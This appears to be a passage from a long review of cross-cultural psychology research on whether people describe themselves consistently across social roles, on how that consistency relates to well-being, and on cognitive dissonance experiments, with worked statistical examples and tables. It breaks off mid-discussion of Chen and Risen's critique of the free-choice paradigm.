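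$$\text{Self}_2 = b_0 + b_1\,\text{Self}_1 + b_2\,\text{Approval}_2 + \text{error}$$

Here $\text{Self}_1$ might be Maria's ratings of herself with her parents, $\text{Self}_2$ her ratings of herself with her friends, and $\text{Approval}_2$ her ratings of what her friends approve of. Without the approval term, $b_1$ is her raw consistency. If $b_1$ is .44 and she rates herself one point higher on "outspoken" than on "quiet" with her parents, we expect her to rate herself .44 of a point higher on "outspoken" than on "quiet" with her friends. With the approval term included, $b_1$ measures the consistency that her friends' approval doesn't account for.

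The researchers then repeated the analysis using only how each student differed from the average in their country for each trait in each situation.

| What predicts what | United States, raw | Japan, raw | United States, distinctive | Japan, distinctive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own traits in one situation → own traits in another | .441 | .286 | .397 | .327 |
| Approved traits in one situation → approved traits in another | .604 | .625 | .389 | .377 |
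| Approved traits → own traits in the same situation | .557 | .344 | .426 | .260 |
| Own traits in one situation → own traits in another, with approval held constant | .196 | .194 | .279 | .281 |

In the raw ratings, a one-point difference between traits in one situation predicted a difference of .44 between the same traits in other situations in the United States, but only about .29 in Japan. When the researchers held approval constant, this gap between the countries disappeared, though the margin of error allows for a difference of about .05 in either direction.

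Both the Japanese and the American students thought people in different situations approved of much the same traits, and the Japanese students matched those traits less closely than students in any other country. Differing expectations could explain the original gap only if Japanese students saw larger differences than Americans do between what, say, their parents and their professors want, and followed those wishes reasonably closely.

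Students could become more consistent by matching what other people approve of, if those people approve of similar things. Approval raises consistency only if a student matches it in both situations, so it contributes roughly .557 × .604 × .557 = .19 in the United States and .344 × .625 × .344 = .07 in Japan. (This assumes that self-ratings and approval ratings are about equally spread out.) The difference, .11 before rounding, is most of the original gap of .155.

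The result counts against Suh's idea that East Asians are less consistent because they tailor themselves to social expectations, and against a related idea, based on Confucianism, that each kind of relationship has its own rules and so calls for different behaviour. But the choice of traits may have made expectations look more alike than they are. Half of the twenty traits were plainly good or bad, and few people want a son or a student to be bossy or irresponsible. A list of only traits like "formal" and "carefree" might have shown bigger differences between what parents, friends and professors want. The figures also average over all six pairs of situations, and in Canada the differences between ethnic groups appeared only in some pairs.

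### How much of the consistency belongs to the person

Subtracting the national averages cut the gap between Japan and the United States from .155 to .070, before the researchers adjusted for approval. So more than half of the gap comes from what students in each country have in common, rather than from how firmly individuals keep their own peculiarities. When they also held approval constant, distinctive consistency was clearly above zero in all nine countries, as Church had predicted, and no lower in Japan than in the United States.

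Locke and colleagues regard distinctive consistency as the critical test between trait theory and the two main cultural theories. If Western cultures teach people to see themselves as independent, or as stable and coherent, Westerners should show more distinctive consistency than East Asians. But the American, Canadian and Australian students didn't show more than the Japanese students.

But the researchers also interpret trait theory as predicting similar levels of consistency everywhere, and the Latin American results don't fit that. With approval held constant, distinctive consistency was about .42 in Ecuador, .41 in Mexico and .40 in Venezuela, compared with .28 in the United States. The researchers suggest that *simpatía*, a Latin American social norm, may lead people to treat friends and acquaintances much as they treat their families. They advise caution because three earlier studies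 with similar methods had not found greater consistency in Latin America.

As in the Canadian study, adjusting for approval may also remove some of the effect of the students' own dispositions. Students in every country tended to think that other people approved of the ways in which they were unusual. Japanese students assumed this less often, so the adjustment would remove less of the effect of their dispositions. There could therefore be a real difference in disposition even though the adjusted figures of .279 and .281 are nearly identical, but it is probably no larger than the difference of .070 before the adjustment.

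### Less obliging, or more modest

Japanese students match approved traits less than anyone else, even though people often describe them as conformists. They may really fall further short of what others want, or they may behave as well as the Americans but take less credit for it. Locke and colleagues consider the second explanation plausible, and cite Heine and Hamamura's 2007 review, which found that East Asians flatter themselves less than Westerners do.

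Suppose Maria and a Japanese student named Yuki behave identically, and both think that everyone wants them to be considerate almost always (6) and lazy almost never (2). Maria rates herself 6 and 2. Yuki remembers her lapses and rates herself 5 and 3. Maria's ratings are four points apart, as other people want them to be, but Yuki's are only two points apart. Yuki therefore seems to match other people's wishes half as well as Maria does, even though they behave the same way. Because Yuki's ratings are closer together, any small change from one situation to another will also lower her consistency more than Maria's, as in the algebra for Suh's Korean students.

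Holding approval constant can't show which explanation is right, because approval affects both what people do and what they claim to do. In other research by Locke, people rated how desirable they found a set of traits and how desirable they thought most people found them, and the two sets of ratings correlated .88. This suggests that removing the influence of approval also removes most of people's tendency to describe themselves favourably, and any real good behaviour that goes with it.

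The British research by Gage, Coker and Jobson also fits the modesty explanation. *An investigation into the influence of cross-cultural differences in self-consistency and desirability* (Gage, 2013) reported the same pattern among 172 British and 122 East Asian participants, with the British more consistent in their desirable traits and the East Asians in their undesirable ones. But the East Asians in the 2015 article had lived in Britain for less than five years, and people who have recently moved abroad may really be awkward or anxious wherever they go, in which case they would be reporting their faults accurately rather than being modest.

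### Moods recorded through the day

A questionnaire about "how I am with my parents" requires people to summarise years of experience, and their beliefs about how a person ought to be may influence the summary. Oishi, Diener and colleagues (2004), in *Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective Experiences across Cultures*, raised this objection to Suh's study. Americans might describe themselves as more consistent than Koreans without being more consistent in daily life.

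The researchers therefore asked students about their moods as they went about their day. For a week, a handheld computer sounded an alarm at five random moments a day. Each time, the students rated six pleasant and five unpleasant moods from 0 to 6, based on how they had felt just before the alarm, and recorded who they were with. Students in India used preset watches and paper forms instead. The analysis covered 92 students in Illinois, 68 Hispanic students in California who spoke Spanish at home, 80 students in Japan and 131 in India.

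Students who felt better than others in one situation, such as being alone, also tended to feel better than others in another, such as being with friends. Between pairs of situations, the average correlation was .52 for pleasant moods and .51 for unpleasant ones. Of the 60 correlations for each kind of mood, 49 were statistically significant for pleasant moods and 44 for unpleasant ones. There were exceptions, such as Japanese students who felt especially good with their families but not with classmates. The Japanese students were not clearly less consistent than the Illinois students in either kind of mood.

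The Japanese students' moods did depend more on who they were with. Being with a friend instead of alone raised their pleasant moods by .56 of a point, compared with .38 for the Illinois students. Being with a romantic partner raised them by 1.36 points, compared with .85. The effect of being with family didn't differ between the groups, which is a little surprising, since the differences in Canadian students' self-descriptions involved their parents.

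For an overall measure, Oishi and colleagues averaged each student's moods with each kind of companion and calculated the standard deviation of those averages. The Japanese students varied more than the Illinois students, by .39 of a standard deviation for pleasant moods and .47 for unpleasant ones. When they were alone, the Japanese students' pleasant moods fluctuated less than those of the Illinois students, so they weren't moodier in general.

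Some of this difference in overall variability may be noise. The Japanese students supplied about 24 usable reports each, compared with 43 in Illinois, and averages based on fewer reports vary more by chance. The larger effects of friends and partners are better evidence, since having fewer reports wouldn't systematically inflate them.

No single theory easily explains the results for the other two groups. Hispanic Californians varied more than Illinois students in both kinds of mood, whereas Latin Americans gave the most consistent descriptions of themselves in the nine-country study. Indians varied more in unpleasant moods but not in pleasant ones. Oishi and colleagues see general support for the idea that people with interdependent selves respond more to their situation. If so, the effect depends on the mood and on who the person is with.

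Asking about the present moment reduces the role of memory, though memory may not distort every comparison. *Emotions across Cultures and Methods* (Scollon, Diener and colleagues, 2004), which drew on the same data collection, found that people's memories of their emotions were biased, but that three ways of measuring emotion still ranked the cultural groups similarly. That finding concerns how much emotion people have, not how much it changes depending on whom they are with. Moods can also change without behaviour changing, since someone may be delighted to see her boyfriend and still talk to him as she talks to everyone else.

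### Diaries of conversations

Two projects involving Timothy Church tracked behaviour instead of mood. In *Prediction and cross-situational consistency of daily behavior across cultures* (2008), Church, Katigbak and others compared 68 people in the United States with 80 in the Philippines, according to a summary from Good Medicine. *Cross-cultural generalizability of the Personality and Role Identity Structural Model (PRISM)*, by Ching, Church and colleagues (2013), reports that the 2008 study found some cultural differences in consistency. Ching and colleagues take this and the study of moods as a hint that daily experience may vary more across roles in collectivist cultures. In questionnaires, however, Filipinos had described themselves about as consistently as Americans.

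Ching and colleagues later studied 308 students in five countries. The students first rated themselves on 25 trait adjectives, both in general and in five roles: with close friends, family, classmates or acquaintances, professors, and strangers. Then, for 14 days, they filled in a form after each conversation of five minutes or more. They recorded whom they had talked to and how well ten of the adjectives, such as "energetic", "kind" and "organized", described them during the conversation. In total, they described nearly 26,000 conversations.

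The second column of the table gives the average correlation between roles in the questionnaire. The next two columns give the effect of roles on people's ratings, averaged over the Big Five traits. This effect is the share of the changes between roles that people in the same country have in common, such as becoming more organised with professors.

| Country | Correlation between roles, questionnaire | Role effect, questionnaire | Role effect, diary | People in the diary analysis |
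|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | .60 | .29 | .18 | 45 |
| Mexico | .53 | .29 | .23 | 45 |
| Malaysia | .59 | .27 | .24 | 47 |
| China | .52 | .16 | .29 | 49 |
| Japan | .55 | .28 | .32 | 17 |

Japan doesn't stand out in the questionnaire. The correlations compare students within a country on one trait at a time, so national averages can't affect them. This agrees with the nine-country study, in which removing those averages shrank the Japanese difference considerably.

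In the diaries, the role effect was smallest in the United States and largest in Japan, and the five countries ranked in the same order on average dialecticism scores. Ching and colleagues found support for no other prediction from cultural psychology, and they describe their cultural comparisons as exploratory.

There are good reasons not to rely on that ranking. The analysis could include only students who had reported conversations in all five roles, which left 17 people in Japan. Role effects tend to look larger in small samples. A standard correction for this lowers the Japanese figure to about .28, the same as the corrected figure for China, and the American figure to .16.

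The order of the countries also changes from trait to trait. For extraversion, the role effect was .43 in China and .23 in Japan, but only .09 in the United States. For conscientiousness, it was .63 in Japan, .50 in the United States and .15 in China. If dialecticism makes people more changeable in general, it's odd that conscientiousness depended so much more on role among American students than among Chinese students.

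A larger role effect also doesn't necessarily mean that individuals change more. The effect would be large if every Japanese student became a little quieter with professors, but it could be close to zero if some American students became much quieter and others much louder.

The diaries do provide some evidence on modesty. In the questionnaire, Japanese students consistently rated themselves lower than the other groups did, and Ching and colleagues suspect they were being self-critical. When students described particular conversations, however, the researchers found no such consistent difference across the Big Five. Perhaps Yuki hesitates to call herself considerate but readily reports that she was helpful to a classmate at lunch. The two methods used different numbers of adjectives, so the comparison isn't exact, but it fits the idea that modesty affects how people summarise themselves more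 than how they describe a single event.

Some of what was unusual about the Japanese answers remained in the diaries. Unlike students elsewhere, the Japanese students described themselves as least agreeable and least conscientious with their families, in both the questionnaire and the diaries. They may really relax their manners at home, as Ching and colleagues tentatively suggest. General modesty would not explain why they rated themselves lowest with their families.

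The questionnaires also predicted the diaries about as well in Japan as in the United States. The average correlation between how students described themselves in a role and their diary ratings in that role was .36 in Japan and .37 in the United States, and ranged from .32 to .48 across the five countries. Japanese students' descriptions of themselves therefore don't seem unusually detached from their daily experience. But the same person supplied both sets of ratings, and someone who wrongly thinks she is quiet with her friends may make the same mistake in her diary.

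### What observers could add

To avoid that problem, someone else has to observe the behaviour, as in the American research that Oishi and colleagues cite. Funder and Colvin filmed college students in three laboratory situations and had independent judges rate their behaviour. The correlations between situations averaged .46. Fearful or timid behaviour correlated .65 between two sessions, although the students as a group were less fearful in the second. Moskowitz observed 56 nursery-school children for eight weeks and found a correlation of .62 between how dominant they were towards adults and towards other children of their own sex. These figures suggest that the consistency in American self-reports isn't just an illusion, but they can't show whether people in Japan or Mexico are more or less consistent than Americans.

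Malloy and colleagues (2004) came closer to a cross-cultural test by comparing what friends and family thought of the same person. Locke and colleagues report that friends and family agreed more in Mexico than in China. So Chinese people may change their behaviour more between friends and family than Mexicans do, even though students in the two countries describe themselves about equally consistently. But a mother and a friend may disagree about someone who behaves the same way with both, because they notice different things or have different standards for what counts as lazy.

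None of these studies observed how the same people behave with parents, friends and teachers in several countries. Researchers could ask students in Osaka and Idaho to record a family dinner, an evening with friends and a meeting with a professor. Judges' ratings of how polite or outspoken each student was might again depend on cultural standards, so it would be safer to begin with things anyone can count, such as how long a student talks and how often she interrupts. If modesty is the main reason for the Japanese questionnaire results, the students in Osaka should change about as much from one recording to the next as those in Idaho. If their behaviour follows the pattern of their moods, they should change more, but the most talkative student at dinner would still tend to be among the most talkative with friends.

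## Whether varying across situations lowers well-being

The link between consistency and well-being is sometimes weaker in Japan and Korea, but it is seldom absent. The evidence therefore does not fully support the suggestion by some cultural psychologists that East Asians can vary across situations without being worse off. It is harder to say how much of the link in any country is due to consistency itself.

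### Who benefits from consistency

Some of the evidence comes from differences among Americans. Susan Cross, Jonathan Gore and Michael Morris (2003), in *The Relational-Interdependent Self-Construal, Self-Concept Consistency, and Well-Being*, measured how far people define themselves through their close relationships. More consistent people reported higher well-being among Americans who did so less, but consistency made little difference among those who did so more. Markus and Kitayama's theory would predict this result. The comparison also avoids some of the problems of comparing countries, because everyone answered the same questions in the same language. Still, Locke lists it among eight studies in which consistent people were better off on every measure, so the exception applies only to some Americans.

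Timothy Church and his collaborators also looked for a link between consistency and adjustment in their 2008 study of six countries. According to Locke and colleagues, more consistent students were better adjusted in all six, but the link was weaker in Japan. If collectivism were the reason, the link should also have been weaker in the Philippines and Malaysia.

Measurement error could explain part of the Japanese result. Japanese students rate their good and bad traits closer together, so the correlation between their ratings in different roles is a less reliable measure of their consistency. Less reliable measures correlate more weakly with other variables. But this effect is probably small. If the true correlation with adjustment were .40 in both countries, and the consistency scores had a reliability of .80 in the United States and .60 in Japan, researchers would observe correlations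 of .40 × √.80 = .36 in the United States and .40 × √.60 = .31 in Japan.

### Feeling good and finding life meaningful

The answer may also depend on what counts as well-being. Heintzelman (2018), in *Eudaimonia in the contemporary science of subjective well-being*, distinguishes hedonic well-being, or pleasure, from eudaimonic well-being, an idea going back to Aristotle that means living virtuously and developing one's full potential. The two can differ, as when a nurse who works nights feels tired and worried for much of the week but still thinks her life worthwhile. *Need Satisfaction and Well-Being* (2013), a study of students in eight countries, measured hedonic well-being by how much positive and negative emotion students felt, and eudaimonic well-being by such things as meaning in life and personal growth.

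Church, Katigbak and colleagues (2014), in *Relating Self-Concept Consistency to Hedonic and Eudaimonic Well-Being in Eight Cultures*, tested both kinds in the same eight countries. In every country, people who varied more between roles felt more negative emotion and were less emotionally stable. The same was true of people whose self-descriptions changed more when they repeated the ratings later. The strength of these links did not differ significantly between cultures.

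Varying across situations was more reliably linked to lower eudaimonic well-being in individualist countries than in collectivist ones, although China only partly fitted the pattern. Students in Japan who vary a lot therefore seem to suffer somewhat more worry and low mood because of it, but they may not find their lives less meaningful.

One possible reason for the difference is that people find meaning in different things. A woman who finds her life meaningful because it expresses who she is may be troubled to notice that she is a different person with each of her friends. If she finds meaning in being a good daughter and a loyal friend, she doesn't need to be the same in both roles. But the difference could also come from the questionnaires. Haas and vanDellen (2020), in *Culture Is Associated With the Experience of Long-Term Self-Concept Changes*, point out that many common measures of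 well-being ask only about the individual and may miss what matters to people in collectivist societies. If a scale misses part of what makes life good in Manila, it will correlate less with other measures there, including measures of consistency.

Suh found that consistency predicted well-being less strongly in Korea, but this doesn't fit the distinction very well, because Suh measured hedonic well-being. Dunkel, Minor and Babineau (2010) found that more consistent people tended to have less negative emotion, and that this link was about as strong in Singapore as in the United States.

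Some of this disagreement is to be expected with samples of this size. If consistency correlated .40 with well-being in the United States and .20 in Korea, a study with 84 Americans and 123 Koreans, as in Suh's dissertation, would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in three. Even a study with 200 students in each country would find one only about six times in ten. So a real cultural difference could easily produce the mixed results researchers have reported.

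To get around the problem of small samples, Bleidorn and Ködding combined 54 of them in *The divided self and psychological (mal) adjustment*. They asked whether people who vary between roles are specialised, with a suitable self for each occasion, or fragmented. Overall, the results favoured fragmentation, but less strongly in less individualistic samples. This is the best evidence that culture matters, but studies from different countries may also have used different traits, roles and measures of adjustment. Combining studies also can't remove a flaw that most of them share, such as an index that partly measures how favourably people describe themselves.

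A more recent Chinese-language review, *The relationship between self-concept consistency and well-being* (Du, 2020), concludes that consistency promotes both kinds of well-being strongly in the West but only weakly in the East. Du attributes this difference to collectivism, interdependent self-construal and dialectical thinking, and argues that these also make East Asians less consistent. This explanation is probably too simple, because the dialectical Chinese students studied by Church and colleagues were as consistent as the Americans. The word "promotes" also implies that consistency is the cause. Du's recommendation to look beyond traits to other levels of personality seems wise, since someone like Bo may vary in his traits while his goals stay the same.

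### Why denying faults counts as consistency

Locke's objection that a desirable self-concept, not a consistent one, predicts well-being is easiest to see with a small example. In his 2006 study, students said only yes or no to each trait, so the correlation between two situations depends on four counts. Let $YY$ be the number of traits a student claims in both situations, $NN$ the number denied in both, $YN$ the number claimed only in one, and $NY$ the number claimed only in the other. Then

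$$r = \frac{YY \cdot NN - YN \cdot NY}{\sqrt{(YY+YN)(YY+NY)(NN+YN)(NN+NY)}}$$

Suppose Ella and Finn each rate themselves on ten good traits and ten bad ones, once as they are with their parents and once as they are with their friends.

| | Yes to both | No to both | Yes only with parents | Yes only with friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ella, good traits | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ella, bad traits | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
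| Finn, good traits | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Finn, bad traits | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Ella and Finn give the same pattern of answers about their good traits but differ on the bad ones. Ella denies every fault in both situations, while Finn admits to three with his parents and three with his friends, only one of which he admits to both times. Across all twenty traits, Ella's correlation is (5 × 11 − 2 × 2)/91 = .56, and Finn's is (6 × 6 − 4 × 4)/100 = .20. On the ten good traits alone, each would score only .05. Ella's high score comes almost entirely from saying yes to most good traits and no to all the bad ones in both situations.

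Someone who denies every fault on a list of traits, in every situation, will look consistent, and she will probably also deny feeling useless on a self-esteem questionnaire. Her consistency and self-esteem scores will then both be high, even if neither trait affects the other. Or she may really have few faults and good reason to feel pleased with herself. In either case, she looks well adjusted because she describes herself favourably.

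Finn could get a high score without denying anything if he admitted to the same three faults with his parents as with his friends. His correlation would then be .60, slightly higher than Ella's. But few people seem to answer like that. Locke counted each type of consistent answer separately for 131 students, who described what they were like with men and women they knew well and with men and women they didn't.

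| Answer given in both situations | Correlation with the consistency index | Correlation with self-worth | Correlation with physical symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to a good trait | .64 | .37 | −.04 |
| No to a good trait | .10 | −.05 | −.08 |
| Yes to a bad trait | −.37 | −.37 | .33 |
| No to a bad trait | .82 | .45 | −.31 |

The index was most closely related to denying the same faults in every situation. Students who admitted to the same faults in every situation tended to score as less consistent, presumably because people who admit to some faults everywhere usually admit to others only in some situations. Only two of the four correlations with self-worth were positive.

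The table is not quite a fair test of whether consistency is good in itself, because students who claim many bad traits in both situations also have many bad traits, and that alone could explain the −.37. A fairer test would compare students who have the same number of faults but differ in how much those faults change with the situation. Locke came close by correlating each student's answers across situations for the bad traits alone. This measure of consistency correlated .16 with self-worth, which was not significant. But 52 students had denied every bad trait in at least one situation, so their answers didn't vary and no correlation could be calculated for them. With only 79 students left, the true figure could be anywhere from about −.06 to .37. Locke's study shows that the usual index is misleading, but it doesn't show that consistency has no benefit.

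Research on self-enhancement supports part of Locke's argument. In *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues combined many studies and found that people with unrealistically flattering views of themselves tend to be better adjusted. In studies that followed people over time, self-enhancement also predicted better adjustment later. The social benefits were smaller. Strangers thought more highly of self-enhancers, but people who had known them for a long time did not.

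Locke's results also seem to hold outside the United States. Gage, Coker and Jobson compared British natives with East Asians living in Britain and found that well-being was higher in people who consistently denied having bad traits and lower in people who consistently claimed them.

### With social approval held constant

Locke and colleagues tested the objection on a much larger sample in the nine-country study. They measured self-esteem with ten statements, and mood by asking students how often in the past month they had felt ten emotions, such as joy, loneliness and worry. They calculated how much consistency differed between students whose well-being was one standard deviation apart.

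| Kind of consistency | Self-esteem | Mood |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | .083 | .077 |
| Raw, with approval held constant | .027 | .018 |
| Distinctive (national averages removed) | .033 | .031 |
| Distinctive, with approval held constant | .022 | .012 |

The average American student had a raw consistency of .441, and a student with self-esteem one standard deviation above average would have a consistency of about .524. Controlling for what students thought other people approved of cut this difference from about .083 to .027. Students with high self-esteem matched other people's wishes more closely, which also made them more consistent.

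The drop from .083 to .027 makes the link seem to weaken more than it did, because holding approval constant also cut the average American consistency from .441 to .196. As a share of that average, the difference associated with self-esteem fell only from 19 to 14 per cent, while the difference associated with mood fell from 17 to 9 per cent.

The adjustment may also remove some of the real benefit of consistency. If a student is patient with everyone and is happy because people like her for it, she benefits from being consistently patient, but the adjusted figure leaves out most of that benefit because everyone approves of patience. The figure is closer to a measure of the benefit of being consistent in ways that other people don't particularly want, such as being somewhat too outspoken everywhere. Even this kind of consistency had a small but statistically significant link with well-being,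 which Locke and colleagues count in favour of the theories that consistency is good for people.

The link differed significantly from the American one only in Malaysia, where it was stronger. The raw difference associated with self-esteem was .070 larger there than in the United States, but only .012 larger when approval was held constant. Malaysian students with high self-esteem seem to have matched other people's wishes unusually well.

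With the strict threshold that Locke and colleagues used, the margin of error on the Malaysian figure was ±.068, and the Japanese sample was smaller, so the study could have missed a link in Japan only half as strong as the American one. It is stronger evidence against a complete reversal than against the modest weakening that earlier studies had reported in Japan. It also measured only hedonic well-being, so its results can't contradict the cultural difference that Church and colleagues found in whether students saw their lives as meaningful.

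### Changes over several years

Haas and vanDellen's study has the longest follow-up of those that include both Americans and Japanese, and its participants were not students. It used two national surveys in which adults rated themselves on thirty adjectives covering the Big Five and agency, a trait that includes being assertive and self-confident. The 630 Japanese participants came from the Tokyo area, were 54 years old on average, and answered twice, about four years apart. The 3,731 Americans were 47 on average and answered about nine years apart. Nobody rated themselves in separate roles, so the study measures how people's general view of themselves changes over time, which may not have the same effects as variation between situations.

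The Americans whose self-descriptions changed more had lower well-being at the second survey, after accounting for how they had felt at the first. This applied to positive and negative emotion, satisfaction with life, a measure of eudaimonic well-being, and how close people felt to their families. In Japan the links were weaker, and Haas and vanDellen conclude that change there doesn't generally go with lower well-being. Even the link with family closeness was stronger among Americans, though instability might have been expected to hurt Japanese people most in their families.

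The direction of change mattered a great deal in the United States. People who came to describe themselves less favourably, particularly as less conscientious or less assertive, had lower well-being, but those who came to describe themselves more favourably did not have correspondingly higher well-being. Haas and vanDellen suggest that American culture discourages change of any kind, so the harm from changing cancels the benefit of improving. But Locke's objection applies here too, because people who come to think worse of themselves will probably report being less happy. A simpler explanation could also account for the missing benefit, such as happy people having little room left to improve.

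The comparison between countries depends partly on an adjustment. The American surveys were nine years apart and the Japanese surveys four, so Haas and vanDellen multiplied the Americans' changes by 4/9 to estimate how much they would have changed in four years. This lowered the average American change from .46 of a point to .20, compared with .48 in Japan. But some of the measured change is random error, which is no larger after nine years than after four, so scaling all of it down makes the Americans look too stable.

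The adjustment also makes the American links with well-being look stronger. If researchers shrink a predictor to 4/9 of its size, its slope becomes 9/4 as steep. They didn't shrink the outcomes, which still reflected nine years of life. The table shows the slopes for people whose self-descriptions became more favourable or less favourable overall. The last column reverses the adjustment by multiplying the American slopes by 4/9, on the assumption that the published slopes put both countries on a common scale. (The margins of error suggest that they do, since they are about as wide for the 3,731 Americans as for the 630 Japanese.)

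| Outcome | Japan | United States | United States, adjustment reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | .04 | .33 | .15 |
| Little negative emotion | .06 | .30 | .13 |
| Satisfaction with life | .10 | .24 | .11 |
| Eudaimonic well-being | .08 | .40 | .18 |
| Closeness to family | .06 | .12 | .05 |

On this rough calculation, the differences for life satisfaction and closeness to family disappear, but the American slopes for positive emotion, negative emotion and eudaimonic well-being are still more than twice the Japanese ones. Haas and vanDellen also found that the trait questionnaire did not work quite the same way in the two countries, so comparisons of the slopes are less secure. Some cultural difference probably remains, but it is much smaller than the published figures suggest.

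### Whether distress comes first

Nearly all this evidence is correlational, and inconsistency could be a result of distress. A man who is easily upset may be calm with friends who treat him gently and irritable with parents who criticise him, while his more placid brother stays calm with both. The first man would describe himself less consistently because of his temperament. Church and colleagues found that variation went with negative emotion and low emotional stability in all eight countries they studied, and argued that it is therefore partly due to temperament, regardless of culture. If so, the part of the link between variation and distress that is common to all cultures is weak evidence that people everywhere need a consistent self.

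Inconsistency could also do harm. *Contextualized self-representations in adulthood* (2007) describes theories in which people draw on their views of themselves to cope with stress. A woman who has just lost her job might cope better if she knew she was as capable at home as she had been at work. But having a separate self for each role could also protect her, since she could feel she had failed at work without feeling she had failed as a mother.

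Some events can affect both a person's consistency and their well-being. A divorce may make someone miserable and also more guarded with his family than with his friends. In Haas and vanDellen's data, an American who became seriously ill might well have become less assertive, less organised and less happy in the same few years. Their analysis allowed for age, sex and education, but not for such events.

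To find out which comes first, researchers would need to measure both things at least twice. If $W$ is well-being and $I$ is inconsistency between roles, they could estimate

$$W_2 = a + bW_1 + cI_1 + \text{error}$$

$$I_2 = d + eI_1 + fW_1 + \text{error}$$

A negative $c$ would mean that inconsistent people later become less happy than others who started out equally happy. A negative $f$ would mean that unhappy people later become more inconsistent. Haas and vanDellen controlled for earlier well-being, as in the first equation, but their predictor was change in self-description instead of inconsistency at the start. They measured that change over the same period as the change in well-being, so they couldn't tell which came first. The longitudinal study by Donahue and colleagues measured inconsistency only at the end, so it could show at most whether poor adjustment comes first.

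Such a study would also need to include people of different ages. Locke and colleagues found that consistency rose slightly with age, even among students aged 30 or younger, and Daukantaitė and Thompson (2014) reported that the relationship between consistency and mental health varies by age group. Varying across situations may not lower well-being equally for a Japanese student who lives with his parents and a Japanese widow of 70.

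## How strongly different cultures demand consistency

How much Japanese or Mexican students vary from role to role doesn't tell us how strongly anyone expects them to stay the same. Some people vary a great deal and don't mind, while others are fairly consistent and feel ashamed of every lapse. A better sign of a norm is how people react when someone breaks it. If Bo's mother overheard him joking loudly with his friends, the signs would be whether he felt he had to explain himself and whether she thought less of him.

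Psychologists have studied both reactions, but seldom as reactions to traits that vary from one relationship to another. They have mostly looked at whether people adjust their attitudes to fit their choices, agree to a request because they agreed to a similar one before, and condemn people who say one thing and do another. A culture could insist on one of these kinds of consistency and be relaxed about the others, or about whether someone's traits stay the same across relationships.

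### Justifying a choice

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of acting against one's attitudes, which people often relieve by changing the attitude. Most cross-cultural research on it uses Jack Brehm's 1956 free-choice experiment. Participants rate several items, such as music albums, then choose to keep one of two that they rated about equally, and later rate all the items again. Anything good about the rejected album or bad about the chosen one is now a reason to think they chose badly. They can get rid of that thought by liking the chosen album more and the rejected one less. The "spread of alternatives" is the sum of these two changes, so if the chosen album's rating rises by 6 points and the rejected album's falls by 5, the spread is 11.

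Heine and Lehman (1997), in *Culture, Dissonance, and Self-Affirmation*, ran this experiment in Vancouver with 66 Canadians and 64 Japanese, most of whom had been abroad for only a few months. Each person picked ten CDs from a list of forty, marked on a 118-millimetre line how much they would like each one, and ranked them. The experimenter said that stocks were low and offered a choice between the CDs ranked fifth and sixth. Before choosing, some people saw made-up personality test results that placed them above either 85 per cent or only 25 per cent of their compatriots on qualities such as loyalty and cooperativeness.

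The invented results tested a theory by the psychologist Claude Steele, who thought that people justify their choices to protect a general sense of being competent and good. If so, people should justify their choices less after praise and more after criticism. As Steele would expect, the Canadians' average spread was 4.3 mm after praise, 9.2 mm with no feedback and 15.8 mm after criticism. The Japanese averages lay between −2 and 3.3 mm, and none differed significantly from zero, although the Japanese believed the criticism more than the Canadians did and felt at least as bad after it. Overall, the gap between the two groups was about half a standard deviation, with a margin of error from roughly .2 to .9.

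This result avoids a problem with the trait questionnaires, because modesty gives people no obvious reason to raise their rating of one CD and lower their rating of another. The Japanese ratings changed as much as the Canadian ones, but not in the direction that would justify the choice. The Canadians wanted the CDs more to begin with, but wanting them more did not go with a larger spread in either group. The Japanese group included more women, and Japanese women showed more spread than Japanese men, so adjusting for sex widened the gap between the countries.

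Heine and Lehman argued that picking the wrong CD isn't very threatening to someone whose identity rests mainly on relationships. But they suggested that freely choosing not to help one's parents could produce something like dissonance in Japan too.

### Choosing with other people in mind

Later experiments tested whether reminders of other people affect how people justify their choices. In *Is There Any "Free" Choice?* (Kitayama, Snibbe and colleagues, 2004), Japanese participants did not justify their choices under the standard procedure, but they did after questionnaires made them think about people who mattered to them, or when simple drawings of faces were in view. European Americans justified their choices in every condition.

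Hoshino-Browne and colleagues (2005) had people choose dishes from a Chinese restaurant, either for themselves or for a close friend. European Canadians justified their choices more when they chose for themselves, while Asian Canadians did so more when they chose for the friend. Japanese participants in a second experiment showed the same pattern as the Asian Canadians. In a third experiment, Asian Canadians justified their choices less after affirming values connected with other people, but this made no difference to European Canadians. Steele's idea that reassurance removes the need to justify a choice seems to hold for both groups, as long as the reassurance concerns something they care about.

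The obvious interpretation is that people everywhere justify doubtful choices, and culture influences which choices they find doubtful. That would fit the view that consistency is a universal need better than Heine and Lehman's original result did, but people may justify their choices for another reason. In Festinger's original theory of 1957, the clash between an attitude and an action is itself uncomfortable. In Steele's version, a person wants to be competent or a good friend, and making her attitudes fit her choice is only one way to feel that she is. If Steele is right, these experiments show more about what people in different cultures want to be good at than about how much they value consistency.

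### How a spread can appear when nobody changes their mind

Another, more technical objection applies to all three sets of experiments. Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that ratings are imprecise. A woman who gives two albums the same rating may still like one slightly more, and she will probably choose that one. Her preference may then show up when she rates the albums again, so on average the chosen album will rise and the other will fall, even if she likes both as much as before.

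A simple case shows how large this false effect can be. Take people who gave both albums the same rating, and suppose that their true liking for the two differs by an amount with standard deviation $\tau$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between this difference and whatever decides their choice. If both are normally distributed, the expected spread without any change of mind is

$$\text{spread} = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\rho\,\tau \approx 0.8\,\rho\,\tau$$

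If $\tau$ were 12 mm on Heine and Lehman's line, the spread would be 8.6 mm for people whose choices followed their preferences closely ($\rho$ = .9) and 2.9 mm for people whose choices followed them only loosely ($\rho$ = .3). The first figure is nearly the spread the Canadians showed when they had no feedback.

Chen and Risen tested the objection on 80 students at the University of Chicago, who ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking, as in the usual experiment, and their chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. The other half chose after the second ranking, but the prints they went on to choose and reject had already moved apart by 1.75 places. Only the difference of 0.45 places could be due to choosing, with a margin of error of about 1.3 places either way. Under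 the usual analysis, Chen and Risen would have reported a significant effect of choice.

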